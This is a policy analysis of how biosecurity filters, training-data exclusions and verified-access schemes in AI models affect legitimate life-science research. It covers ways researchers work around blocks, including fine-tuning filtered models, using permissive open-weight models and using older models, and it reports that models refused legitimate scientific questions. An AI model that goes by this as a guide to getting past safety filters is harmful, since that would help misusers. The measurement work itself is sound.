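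Developers have filtered the training data of specialised biology models in a similar way. Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences instead of text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) explain that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The model can predict the effects of mutations in many kinds of organism, but its predictions for human virus proteins are close to chance.

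That exclusion covers far more than dangerous pathogens. It includes viruses that attack only crops and the adeno-associated virus that gene therapists rely on. A plant pathologist who asks Evo 2 about a crop virus will get a number that looks like any other prediction. The harm to research may then include experiments based on a bad prediction as well as the missing help.

In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the protein model ESM3. They removed viral proteins and certain toxins from the training data of the small version that anyone can download. That version performed poorly on viral proteins but still performed well on others.

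A company can switch off a classifier for one customer because the classifier is a separate program. A model's knowledge is harder to isolate because training spreads it across billions of parameters that are adjusted together. If the material was left out of the training data, there is nothing to switch back on. A company that wants to help a vetted virologist then has a few alternatives, all with drawbacks.

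The easiest way to work around a model's missing knowledge is to put the relevant documents into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way. This helps a virologist who knows which paper is relevant, but it is much less useful to one who wants the model to connect findings from across the field or suggest papers they don't know.

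Researchers could also train a model further on the missing material. The filtered text models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such training, so restoring the knowledge would not be quick. Evo 2 was easier to change. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained it further on 110 viruses that infect people, and it regained some of the missing ability. It then scored 0.6 at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any recovery is a security concern, but a model with that score would be of little use to a vaccine developer.

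The company could also train a second, complete model for vetted users. This gives them the most help, but the company has to pay for much of the training twice and guard the complete version. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a way to avoid paying twice. They trained small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in one set of parameters, which a developer could then delete. In principle, a company could get both versions from a single training run, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work in a leading commercial model.

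A 2026 proposal in *Science*, supported by more than 100 scientists, would control sensitive data before any developer can train on them. It would sort biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels" and leave the great majority open. It would mainly restrict new data that link a pathogen's genes to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could still use the restricted data, so much of the loss would be time spent applying for access. But ordinary AI models would not be trained on these data, so even an approved virologist would need a specially trained model to get AI help that draws on them. Nobody has yet measured these losses.

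### Running the same tasks with and without limits

The most direct way to measure all these losses is to run the same tasks on a restricted and an unrestricted version of one model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are close to such a pair, and a laboratory with access to both could run the comparison itself. The result would underestimate the losses because Mythos keeps some filters. Measuring the loss from missing training data requires the developer to supply two versions, one trained with the data and one without it.

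The team should choose tasks from the laboratory's recent work and decide how to score and analyze them before starting. The tasks should also be ones that people often finish. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine of 153 participants completed the main set, too few to show anything but a very large effect. The researchers learned more by recording how far each person got through 22 smaller steps.

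An AI agent that keeps no memory between runs can attempt the same task many times under both conditions. ABLE's ten runs per task are a reasonable example to follow. People remember what they did, so each scientist should do two closely matched tasks, one with each version, in random order. This compares scientists with themselves, which matters because they differ so much in skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), most of the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds did only one task each, so differences between people could make the AI's effect harder to detect. If the time difference within a pair of tasks typically varies by three hours, detecting an average loss of one hour takes about 70 pairs.

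Software should log when each task starts, is blocked, resumes and ends. The scientist marks which periods were hands-on work and which were waiting. The log should run until the scientist has a usable result or gives up, because much of the time lost to a weak answer is spent checking and correcting it.

At least two specialists should then grade the final results without knowing which version produced them. Someone else has to remove model names, refusal messages and fallback notices first. If a scientist spent extra hours bringing a poor answer up to standard, the lost time is in the log and the grade will look normal. If the result stayed worse, the team should report the lower grade separately and not also convert it into hours.

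The limited version may also give worse answers without any notice, which requires a separate check. The team compares the grades of the limited and unlimited versions on the tasks where the limited version showed no refusal or fallback. Dropping the refused tasks for only one version would mislead, since they may be harder than the rest. The team then repeats the comparison on matched non-sensitive tasks. Suppose the limited version scores 79 on ordinary tasks and 66 on sensitive ones, while the unlimited version scores 80 on both. The limited version is one point worse on ordinary tasks and 14 points worse on sensitive ones, so about 13 points of the loss depend on the subject. The cause could be deliberate weakening, a fallback that the software failed to report, or a gap in the training data. The team can rule out a fallback by checking the record of which model answered.

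An invented result for 100 tasks shows how much an ordinary count of refusals could miss.

| What happened with the limits on | Tasks | Hours lost per task | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible fallback | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Refusal | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Worse answer with no notice | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Refusals account for 36 of the 62 lost hours. To include all 62 hours in the cost formula, an estimator would count each task as one request, enter 40% as the share blocked, and replace the part in square brackets with 1.55 hours, the average loss across the 40 affected tasks.

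## Accounting for workarounds

The time a scientist loses to a refusal depends largely on the alternatives available. In a hypothetical case, a filter blocks 1,000 legitimate requests in a year. For 800 of them, scientists find an adequate answer elsewhere after half an hour. The other 200 have no substitute, and scientists spend six hours on each doing the work by hand.

The loss is 1,600 hours (800 × 0.5 + 200 × 6). Ignoring substitutes and counting six hours for every block gives 6,000 hours, almost four times the actual loss. This is equivalent to setting s, the share of blocks with a substitute, to zero instead of 80% in the cost formula. Leaving out the time spent on the 800 switches sets the switching time, t1, to zero and gives 1,200 hours, a quarter too little.

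### Substitutes under earlier restrictions

Pathogen researchers have long used weakened strains to avoid the select-agent rules. *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium, causes melioidosis, which kills about 89,000 people a year. It is a top-tier select agent, and the required high-containment laboratories raise costs and slow data collection, according to *An avirulent Burkholderia pseudomallei ∆purM strain with atypical type B LPS*. The government has exempted certain weakened strains, which scientists can handle in an ordinary microbiology laboratory. In *Mechanisms of Resistance to Folate Pathway Inhibitors in Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a team used one such strain for most of its experiments to avoid dual-use concerns.

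The team still needed approved laboratories for its work with virulent strains. These laboratories have to pay for registration, security and background checks no matter how few experiments they run, so the team probably saved a smaller share of its costs than the share of experiments it moved.

A weakened version of a select agent stays on the list until someone produces enough evidence to exempt it. *Modern Development and Production of a New Live Attenuated Bacterial Vaccine* reports that developers of a vaccine against tularemia, another bacterial disease, ran a series of experiments in mice and cells to support removing their strain from the list. Those experiments are part of the work the substitute requires, though later users of the strain also benefit from them.

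Virologists can use a harmless stand-in to help measure whether someone's antibodies block a dangerous virus such as Ebola. The stand-in has the dangerous virus's surface protein and another virus's core, and it cannot reproduce. The test with live Ebola can take about nine days and requires a maximum-containment laboratory. These laboratories are so scarce that a single one in Marburg, Germany, analysed samples from most of the early vaccine trials, according to *A review of Phase I trials of Ebola virus vaccines*.

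Using a stand-in mainly reduces scientific validity. *Pseudotyping of VSV with Ebola virus glycoprotein is superior to HIV-1* (Steeds, Hall and colleagues, 2020) compared two stand-ins with live Ebola virus, using blood plasma from 30 Ebola survivors and ten other people. One stand-in had the core of VSV, a livestock virus, and the other had the core of HIV. In this comparison, a correlation of 1 would mean the stand-in ranked the samples exactly as the live virus did.

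| | VSV core | HIV core |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors whose antibodies the test missed | 1 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Other people the test wrongly flagged | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correlation with live virus, all samples | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with live virus, survivors only | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Both correlations fall when the comparison leaves out the ten people who had no Ebola antibodies. Telling survivors from everyone else is easier than ranking the survivors, so the VSV stand-in may be good enough to identify who has had Ebola but not to choose between two similar vaccines. Some stand-ins for other viruses do better. *More Than Just Gene Therapy Vectors* cites correlations of 0.915 for rabies and 0.88 for MERS. Researchers could calculate these figures only because some laboratories had access to the live viruses.

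Researchers can also move the work to a different funder, as stem cell researchers did with state and private money, or to a different country. Pathogen researchers could in principle have gone to Germany, which Morse notes passed no new biosecurity laws after the 2001 attacks, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a select-agent project moving abroad to avoid such laws. The nearest evidence concerns collaboration. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate at home or abroad. Scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed said their partnerships had survived, but that limits on sending organisms, particularly to foreign partners, made the work much slower. An AI user, by contrast, can send a question to a foreign company's model in seconds.

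Scientists can also change topics. Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select-agent research rather than meet the legal requirements. They kept working, so a count of active scientists would show no loss. But much of what they knew about a particular pathogen may have been of little use in their new field, though nobody has measured this.

### Where a scientist can take a refused question

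The quickest substitute for a restricted AI model is often an older one from the same company, because the scientist already has an account and knows how it behaves. A colleague may give a better answer than any model, but the estimate then has to include the colleague's time too. The scientist can also search the literature by hand, but the time this takes is part of t2 in the cost formula.

Another company's best model may be just as capable. SecureBio found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5, with its biology filter switched off, scored at or near the top on SecureBio's tests of expert biology knowledge and beat every human expert. But a researcher who switches models may be refused again. Suppose company A refuses 30 out of 100 requests and company B refuses 20 of the same 100. B would answer 24 of the 30 that A refused if the refusals were unrelated, but only ten if all of B's refusals were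 among A's 30. Filters tend to react to the same subjects, so multiplying the two companies' refusal rates will usually overestimate s.

Open-weight models refuse less. The best direct evidence of how well their answers replace refused ones is the saponin comparison of September 2026. Constantinides, a microbial genomics researcher, gave the models tools for searching and reading papers. Quick, who had written the question, graded the reports.

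| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min 0 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
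| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | – |

Two open-weight models got the top grades, but they ran on their maximum setting, while Opus 5 ran one step lower. On the "high" setting, Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 and the other three open-weight models did worse. The results therefore support the claim that open-weight models matched Opus 5 on this question, but not that they beat it.

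DeepSeek's grade differed by 25 points between settings, though the better report took less time and cost only a cent more. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since each model ran only once per setting. Constantinides and Quick found the facts in all the reports very accurate, but some reports were less critical of the literature than others. Some repeated a claim that the method cannot detect RNA viruses, citing a study that had not tested for them. Quick caught this, but a newcomer might not have, and the time spent checking for such errors should be included in t1.

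The comparison shows that good substitutes existed for one refused question, but it provides very little evidence about s. Even if only 5% of refused questions had an adequate substitute, a question picked at random would still have one 5% of the time, so a single success can't rule out a value of s that low. The two researchers also didn't pick at random, because they wanted a question with few published studies and a counterintuitive answer. That makes it a demanding test of literature review, but not of protein design or data analysis. A second person grading the answers might also have changed some grades by ten points, enough to change which model came first.

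### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a publicly available closed model first had the same score as the open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so figures from a release date make open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

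Several organisations publish similar estimates. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. One of them, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

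| Date | Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
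| September 2026 | Mozilla | Task length | About 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. A laboratory's own unpublished problems are more like the private benchmarks, so the larger gap is the safer assumption.

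None of the figures in the table is specific to biology. The closest evidence is an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

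How much a gap in months worsens answers also depends on the length of the task. According to Mozilla, both open-weight and closed models can do tasks that take less than eight hours, and the four-month gap appears on tasks of eight to 12 hours. An open-weight model might therefore fully replace a closed one for a short literature question but be a poor substitute for an analysis that would take a person two days.

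### Substitutes for people with harmful aims

An open-weight model that lets a scientist work around a blocked question is also available to someone planning an attack. SecureBio argues that even the most robust safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" when capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. The best open-weight model in its BioTIER test refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts.

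Good substitutes can even increase the research time lost per unit of harm prevented. In the example at the start of this section, scientists lost 6,000 hours to the filter if they had no substitutes and 1,600 if they did. Suppose the filter would prevent ten units of expected harm if nobody had a substitute. If misusers can replace 80% of the blocked help, as the scientists can, it prevents only two. The time lost per unit then rises from 600 hours to 800, because scientists still lose time switching. If misusers can replace only 40%, the filter prevents six units, and scientists lose about 267 hours per unit. Estimators therefore need separate substitution rates for scientists and misusers.

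Misusers might have worse substitutes than scientists, because the most dangerous work may depend on the hardest tasks, where models can differ more than their average scores suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave models 41 software flaws to exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never achieved the most serious outcome, full control of the target program, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. If biology follows the same pattern, a filter on the best closed models could deny an attacker the help that matters most while scientists get most of theirs elsewhere. However, nobody has published a comparable test for biology, and some scientists also need help with the hardest tasks.

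A delay of some months may also be valuable in itself. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's warning that the shrinking gap in cybersecurity gives defenders less time to prepare. This argument is weaker for biology, because a software company can fix a flaw within four months, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. The delay would help more with quicker defences, such as improving the checks DNA suppliers run on orders.

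The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first. If developers did the same for biology, or withheld some models altogether, filters on closed models would provide more protection but also hinder scientists more.

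### Estimating the share with an adequate substitute

A company's logs show whether users stay or leave after a block. Suppose that after 200 blocks, 90 users accept the fallback model's answer and continue, and 110 leave. Those who left may all have found an answer elsewhere, or none of them may have, so s could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. Even 45% is too high if some of the accepted answers weren't good enough. A university that routes its staff's AI requests through one system can narrow the range, because it can see when staff send a blocked question to another company.

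A panel of users can record workarounds that logs miss, such as asking a colleague or searching the library. The organisers choose scientists at random and ask them to note, on the day of each block, what they tried next, how long it took and whether the result was usable. If 50 scientists record eight blocks each, the panel has 400 records, but records from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 400 records give about as much information as 90 independent ones, and an estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points instead of five. Recruiting more scientists reduces this margin more than following the same ones for longer.

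To check whether the substitutes were adequate, specialists can run a random sample of blocked requests on the tools that the laboratory is allowed to use and grade the answers without knowing which tool produced them. Counting a request as covered if any tool passes assumes that the scientist would have found the right one. In the saponin comparison, with a pass mark of 80%, someone who tried everything would have found a passing report, but someone who picked one of the eight reports at random would have had a one-in-four chance of getting one.

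The panel and the grades are most useful together. To estimate the share of blocked requests that still get a passing answer, evaluators can multiply the share that scientists take to each substitute by the share of that substitute's answers that pass, then add up the results. The figures here are invented.

| What scientists did next | Share of blocked requests | Answers that passed | Contribution to s |
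|---|---|---|---|
| Used an older model | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Used an open-weight model | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Asked a colleague | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Gave up or did it by hand | 20% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 53% |

If the graded runs also show that some permitted tool could have answered 80% of the requests, the 27-point gap between 80% and 53% comes from people who chose the wrong tool or didn't look for one. The cost formula should use 53%, because it reflects what the scientists actually lost. A university could close part of the gap by telling its staff which tools work for which tasks, without changing the filter.

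Any value of s needs a date and a list of the tools scientists could use at the time. An estimate from October 2026, for example, would not include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

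## Giving verified researchers more access

A scientist who finds no adequate substitute for a blocked answer can apply to the company for verified access. The company checks who applicants are and what they are working on, then gives those it approves answers that its filters would block for everyone else. This can reduce how much the restrictions hinder research without changing the rules for the public. But the checks take time, and some legitimate scientists fail them or never apply.

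### OpenAI's four programmes

OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An institution applies through its account representative, and OpenAI reviews the institution's biosafety and security controls and intended use. After approval, the models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still refuse anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

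The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* apply to the company's ordinary models. Someone with authority to act for the organisation fills in a form, proves their identity and affiliation, and describes research that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, quality control, supervised teaching and assessing life-science companies. On the form, the organisation vouches for three safeguards: a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It also agrees to cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms, so a university's lawyers may want to review that clause before anyone signs. The terms list the permitted kinds of work but don't specify which requests the models will stop refusing, so a laboratory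 can't tell from them how many of its blocked requests would be allowed.

GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models that OpenAI built for life scientists. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States, and an update on September 11 opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, applicants during the preview also had to show government ID and give basic business information.

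OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current procedure for an institution:

1. A verified member of the organisation who may represent it opens a request.
2. The organisation completes its own verification.
3. The applicant describes the research and the intended use.
4. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which of two tiers the organisation qualifies for.
5. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation.
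6. An administrator adds the approved staff and switches the model on for them.

The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses an older model and has stricter monitoring. The upper tier, Research, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and moving up requires another review. In enterprise accounts the newer model stays off for its first two weeks unless an administrator enables it, so a scientist may still have to wait after being approved. An estimate that counts only the time until approval will miss that delay.

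Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff. A laboratory can't build GPT-Rosalind into a public tool, and it needs separate approval to call the model from its own programs. The head of an academic laboratory at a US university can apply for free seats through another route, but that route doesn't allow programmatic access, and approval covers only that laboratory.

The fourth programme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, sponsors use of GPT-Rosalind instead of charging for it. It is for teams that build defences against outbreaks, such as early detection systems. Academic, nonprofit and commercial teams anywhere can apply, and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense program* accepts both finished applications and new ideas. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also extended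 access to selected US government and allied partners and to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines. A laboratory that studies how a virus enters cells, without trying to develop a product, might struggle to qualify.

None of these descriptions gives a target time for a decision. Anyone estimating the wait has to collect four dates from each applicant: when they applied, when OpenAI approved them, when the model was switched on and when they first used it.

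A refusal or a long wait for access hinders a scientist less when the ordinary model is nearly as good. OpenAI found that the launch version of GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 kinds of research task in LABBench2. Its largest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. On the other five kinds of task, a scientist without access would have lost little, provided GPT-5.4 answered the question. OpenAI also gave everyone the software that connects its models to more than 50 biological databases and tools.

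### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026) described an access programme that the company was setting up with the US government while Fable still blocked professional biology. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September. It reportedly has two levels, one for routine work, renewed yearly, and one for high-risk work, which Anthropic approves project by project for six months. Anyone making an estimate should check both periods against the current application terms, because the difference between them greatly affects the burden of staying approved.

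Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos as available to organisations that pass the company's verification programmes. Mythos is a less restricted twin of Fable, but GPT-Rosalind has no such twin, so the effect of its limits is harder to measure. If a laboratory does better with GPT-Rosalind than with GPT-5.5, the cause could be its looser limits or its specialised training.

Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts and answers also applies to verified users, because its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers all Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them.

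Laboratories should also check which models an approval covers. Anthropic's separate cybersecurity programme lets approved teams use advanced capabilities on Mythos and on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 refused the question about removing human DNA from patient samples, so a biologist whose analysis software runs on Opus would gain little from an approval that covered only Mythos.

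### Verifying a person, an institution or a project

A company that verifies individuals can let them keep their access when they change jobs. But a passport and a publication record establish a person's identity and skills, not their intentions, and the company has no one else to contact if it notices unusual activity on the account.

OpenAI mostly verifies institutions, so one application can cover many people, and the institution takes on part of the supervision. If an application takes 20 hours, that is 24 minutes per user at an institute with 50 users, but ten hours per user at a two-person start-up. OpenAI also relies on the institution's own controls, which may be excellent at Moderna but elsewhere may consist of supervision by one busy professor.

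Reviewers learn the most about risk when they approve each project, since the same virologist may run one harmless study and one alarming one. But project approval fits badly with how research develops. A team that sets out to study one viral protein may find after two months that another matters more, and then has to ask whether its approval still applies. OpenAI's biology terms combine the two approaches. The institution is the customer, but it may use the models only for the activities in its application and has to report material changes.

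An access scheme also needs a limit on which questions the model will answer for approved researchers. OpenAI's special access programme sets this limit in much the same place as BioTIER, between dual-use questions and questions about catastrophic harm. Under such a scheme, a vaccine researcher can still trigger the catastrophic-harm filter, so verification reduces the share of requests blocked, but not to zero. A company could set narrower limits, such as letting an antivenom laboratory ask about toxins but not virology. This would limit the damage from a stolen account, but the laboratory would have to apply again whenever its interests widened.

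### Who does the checking, and when

Companies can see what users ask and connect an application with later behaviour, but they know much less about a stranger's employment or criminal record. Universities know their staff and often have biosafety committees that already review risky experiments. However, they benefit when their own researchers get access, and one careless university would make verification less reliable for everyone. Governments can search police and intelligence files, but they work slowly, and the US government cannot easily vet a microbiologist in Jakarta. It probably makes sense for universities to confirm employment and purpose, governments to run background checks on the few people doing the riskiest work, and companies to watch for misuse.

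The timing of the review can matter more than who conducts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists apply and each review takes four weeks. If nobody gets access until their review ends, the scientists wait a combined 4,000 weeks. The company could instead admit everyone provisionally after an identity check, then suspend access for the 5% whose use looks worrying during a two-week investigation. This would reduce the combined wait to 100 weeks, but someone with bad intentions could get less restricted answers for up to four weeks. That risk may be acceptable for routine molecular biology, but hardly for work on making viruses spread.

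OpenAI's two Rosalind tiers involve a similar tradeoff. Laboratories in the Discovery tier pass less review than those in the Research tier but accept stricter monitoring.

### What vetting costs in other fields

The select-agent rules are the strictest comparison. In 2010, newcomers to the US Army's infectious disease institute waited six to nine months, partly because of the Army's own requirements. The paperwork itself is modest. The CDC first estimated it at 3,504 hours a year in total and later at 8,919, or about 15 and 38 hours per institution if each of the 233 security plans it counted came from a different institution.

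Researchers who work with Schedule I drugs, the US legal category that includes heroin and LSD, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and submit a research protocol. Federal regulations give the agency seven days to pass the application to the health department, which then has 21 days, or 30 for a clinical study, to judge the researcher and the protocol. The agency has another ten days to issue the certificate, for a total of 38 days, or 47 for a clinical study. But Nora Volkow, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in 2020 that researchers reported waits of more than a year for a new registration. The official deadlines apply only to complete applications and exclude the time a laboratory needs to install secure storage or get a state licence. AI companies' processing times could similarly understate how long researchers wait for access.

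The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 gave some of these researchers a faster route. Someone already registered for Schedule I or II research can begin certain federally supported projects 30 days after notifying the agency. AI companies could offer repeat applicants a similar route, since the first check already established who they are.

Genetic data are the most encouraging example. Files that link people's DNA to their illnesses could identify study participants, so NIH releases many of these files only to approved researchers. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (Ramos, Din-Lovinescu and colleagues, 2013) reviewed one NIH committee that controlled access to data from six genetic studies. Through 2011 the committee received 945 project requests and approved 79%. The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to eight in 2011. The review found eight violations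 of the access terms. Most were procedural, and none breached participants' confidentiality.

That committee only had to check whether a proposed use fitted the data's terms of use. Judging whether a virology project is too dangerous takes more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement. The eight-day median also excludes the time that applicants and their universities spent preparing a request, because it is measured from when the committee received it.

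### Bounding the cost for AI

These examples give a rough range for AI. In the table, each scientist is assumed to lose two hours of work a week to blocks while waiting for access. The quick case uses the genetic-data committee's eight-day wait and the five hours of paperwork that the CDC allowed for a new select-agent registration, shared by ten scientists. The middle case uses the 38-day schedule for drug research and 15 hours of paperwork, shared by five scientists. The slow case uses a one-year wait and 38 hours of paperwork, all done by one scientist.

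| | Wait | Hours lost while waiting | Application hours per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 days | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 38 days | 10.9 | 3 |
| Slow | 1 year | 104 | 38 |

Of the two columns of hours, only the application hours go into the cost formula as time spent on applications. The hours lost while waiting come from blocked requests, which the formula already counts separately.

Applicants for AI access should usually wait less time than in the slow case, because there are no vials to secure or buildings to inspect. But a large number of applications could lengthen the wait. The genetic-data committee handled around 200 requests a year. If everyone with one of Anthropic's 10,000 subscriptions for scientists applied for looser limits within a year, reviewers would receive about 50 times as many. Approving institutions instead of individuals would make the queue much shorter.

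Renewals can delay research more than the first application does. Suppose a high-risk project gets six months of access at a time, each approval takes 38 days, and the laboratory can't apply for renewal until its current access expires. It then spends 17% of its time waiting (38 of every 221 days). If it can apply two months before expiry, it doesn't have to wait again after the first approval. A company can allow this without loosening any safety check.

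The time an application takes also affects who applies. A researcher who loses two hours a week to the filter can save up to 104 hours a year, so even a 38-hour application is worthwhile. A researcher who loses two hours a month can save at most 24, so the same application would take longer than it saves. They will keep working around the filter, and the programme will have no record that they needed access.

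### People and institutions left outside

OpenAI's programmes for biology all work mainly through organisations, so a retired virologist who still publishes, or a freelance analyst between contracts, may have no institution to apply on their behalf. OpenAI's biology terms also ask about insider-risk controls, such as separation of duties for staff with special privileges, which is difficult for a company with only three people.

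Access also depends on location. GPT-Rosalind was limited to US customers from its April launch until September 11. Its academic plan is still only for US universities, so a university laboratory in Nairobi needs a business agreement or a sponsored biodefence project. Price is also a barrier, because OpenAI began charging its published rates on October 5. Anthropic offers scientists worldwide standard subscriptions free for a year and premium ones for $15 a month, but neither lifts the limits on biology.

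Even an identity check can exclude people. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards, employee badges, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences. It covers the company's general check, not specifically the life sciences programme.

A programme's approval rate overstates the share of scientists who get the access they need. Suppose 60% of the scientists who need looser access limits belong to an eligible organisation, 80% of those apply, and the company approves 79% of applications, the same rate as the genetic-data committee. Only 38% of the scientists who need access would then get it. To find the other 62%, an estimator has to start with a list of working scientists rather than applicants.

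Excluding the people whom verification misses may harm science out of proportion to their number. Newcomers produced most of the growth once access to the engineered mice opened. If AI access follows the same pattern, the people missed include many who would have used it in new ways.

Companies can answer that opening access in stages is better than waiting until they can vet everyone. OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind beyond the United States within five months. Companies also have a security reason to require an institutional affiliation, since an attacker would choose a process that accepts anyone with a plausible story. Universities or scientific societies could vouch for small laboratories nearby, much as a host institution sponsors a visiting researcher. They would probably want protection from liability first, because OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for claims that result from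 misuse.

### Companies deciding who does research

Verified access gives a few companies a say in which biologists work with the best tools, and one of them, Anthropic, now does biology itself. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports that the company has opened a laboratory where Claude will control robots, and that in June it began developing drugs for diseases the pharmaceutical industry neglects. In Anthropic's own test, half of the 12 protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed succeeded, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. If that advantage holds up in larger tests, a laboratory without access could fall behind the same company that decides whether to grant it access.

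Anthropic told Reuters that it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". There is no evidence that it has turned down an applicant for commercial reasons, but the conflict of interest still exists. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and do not provide for an appeal to an outside body.

A laboratory that one company rejects can try another or use an open-weight model. These options are adequate for ordinary work, where good substitutes exist. They are less adequate for the hardest tasks, and they fail if the companies adopt the same criteria or share lists of rejected applicants.

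Government involvement would reduce the companies' discretion but create other problems. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government lifted the controls. NIH's 2025 suspensions of tuberculosis research show how broadly officials can apply a vague definition of danger. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and an independent appeal would help whether companies or the government run the checks. The appeal should cover judgements as well as facts, unlike the select-agent programme's appeal, which the National Research Council criticised.

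### Unpublished ideas in company logs

A detailed question to a model can reveal an unpublished hypothesis, drug target or result. Scientists who fear this may discuss their best ideas only with colleagues and use the model for routine work. The access programme would then look successful, because few requests were blocked and users were satisfied, even though scientists got no help from the model with their most important questions.

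One reason the companies give for monitoring is that accounts get stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that stolen customer logins are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. A verified biology account would be an especially attractive target, since the thief would gain permissions that took someone else weeks to obtain.

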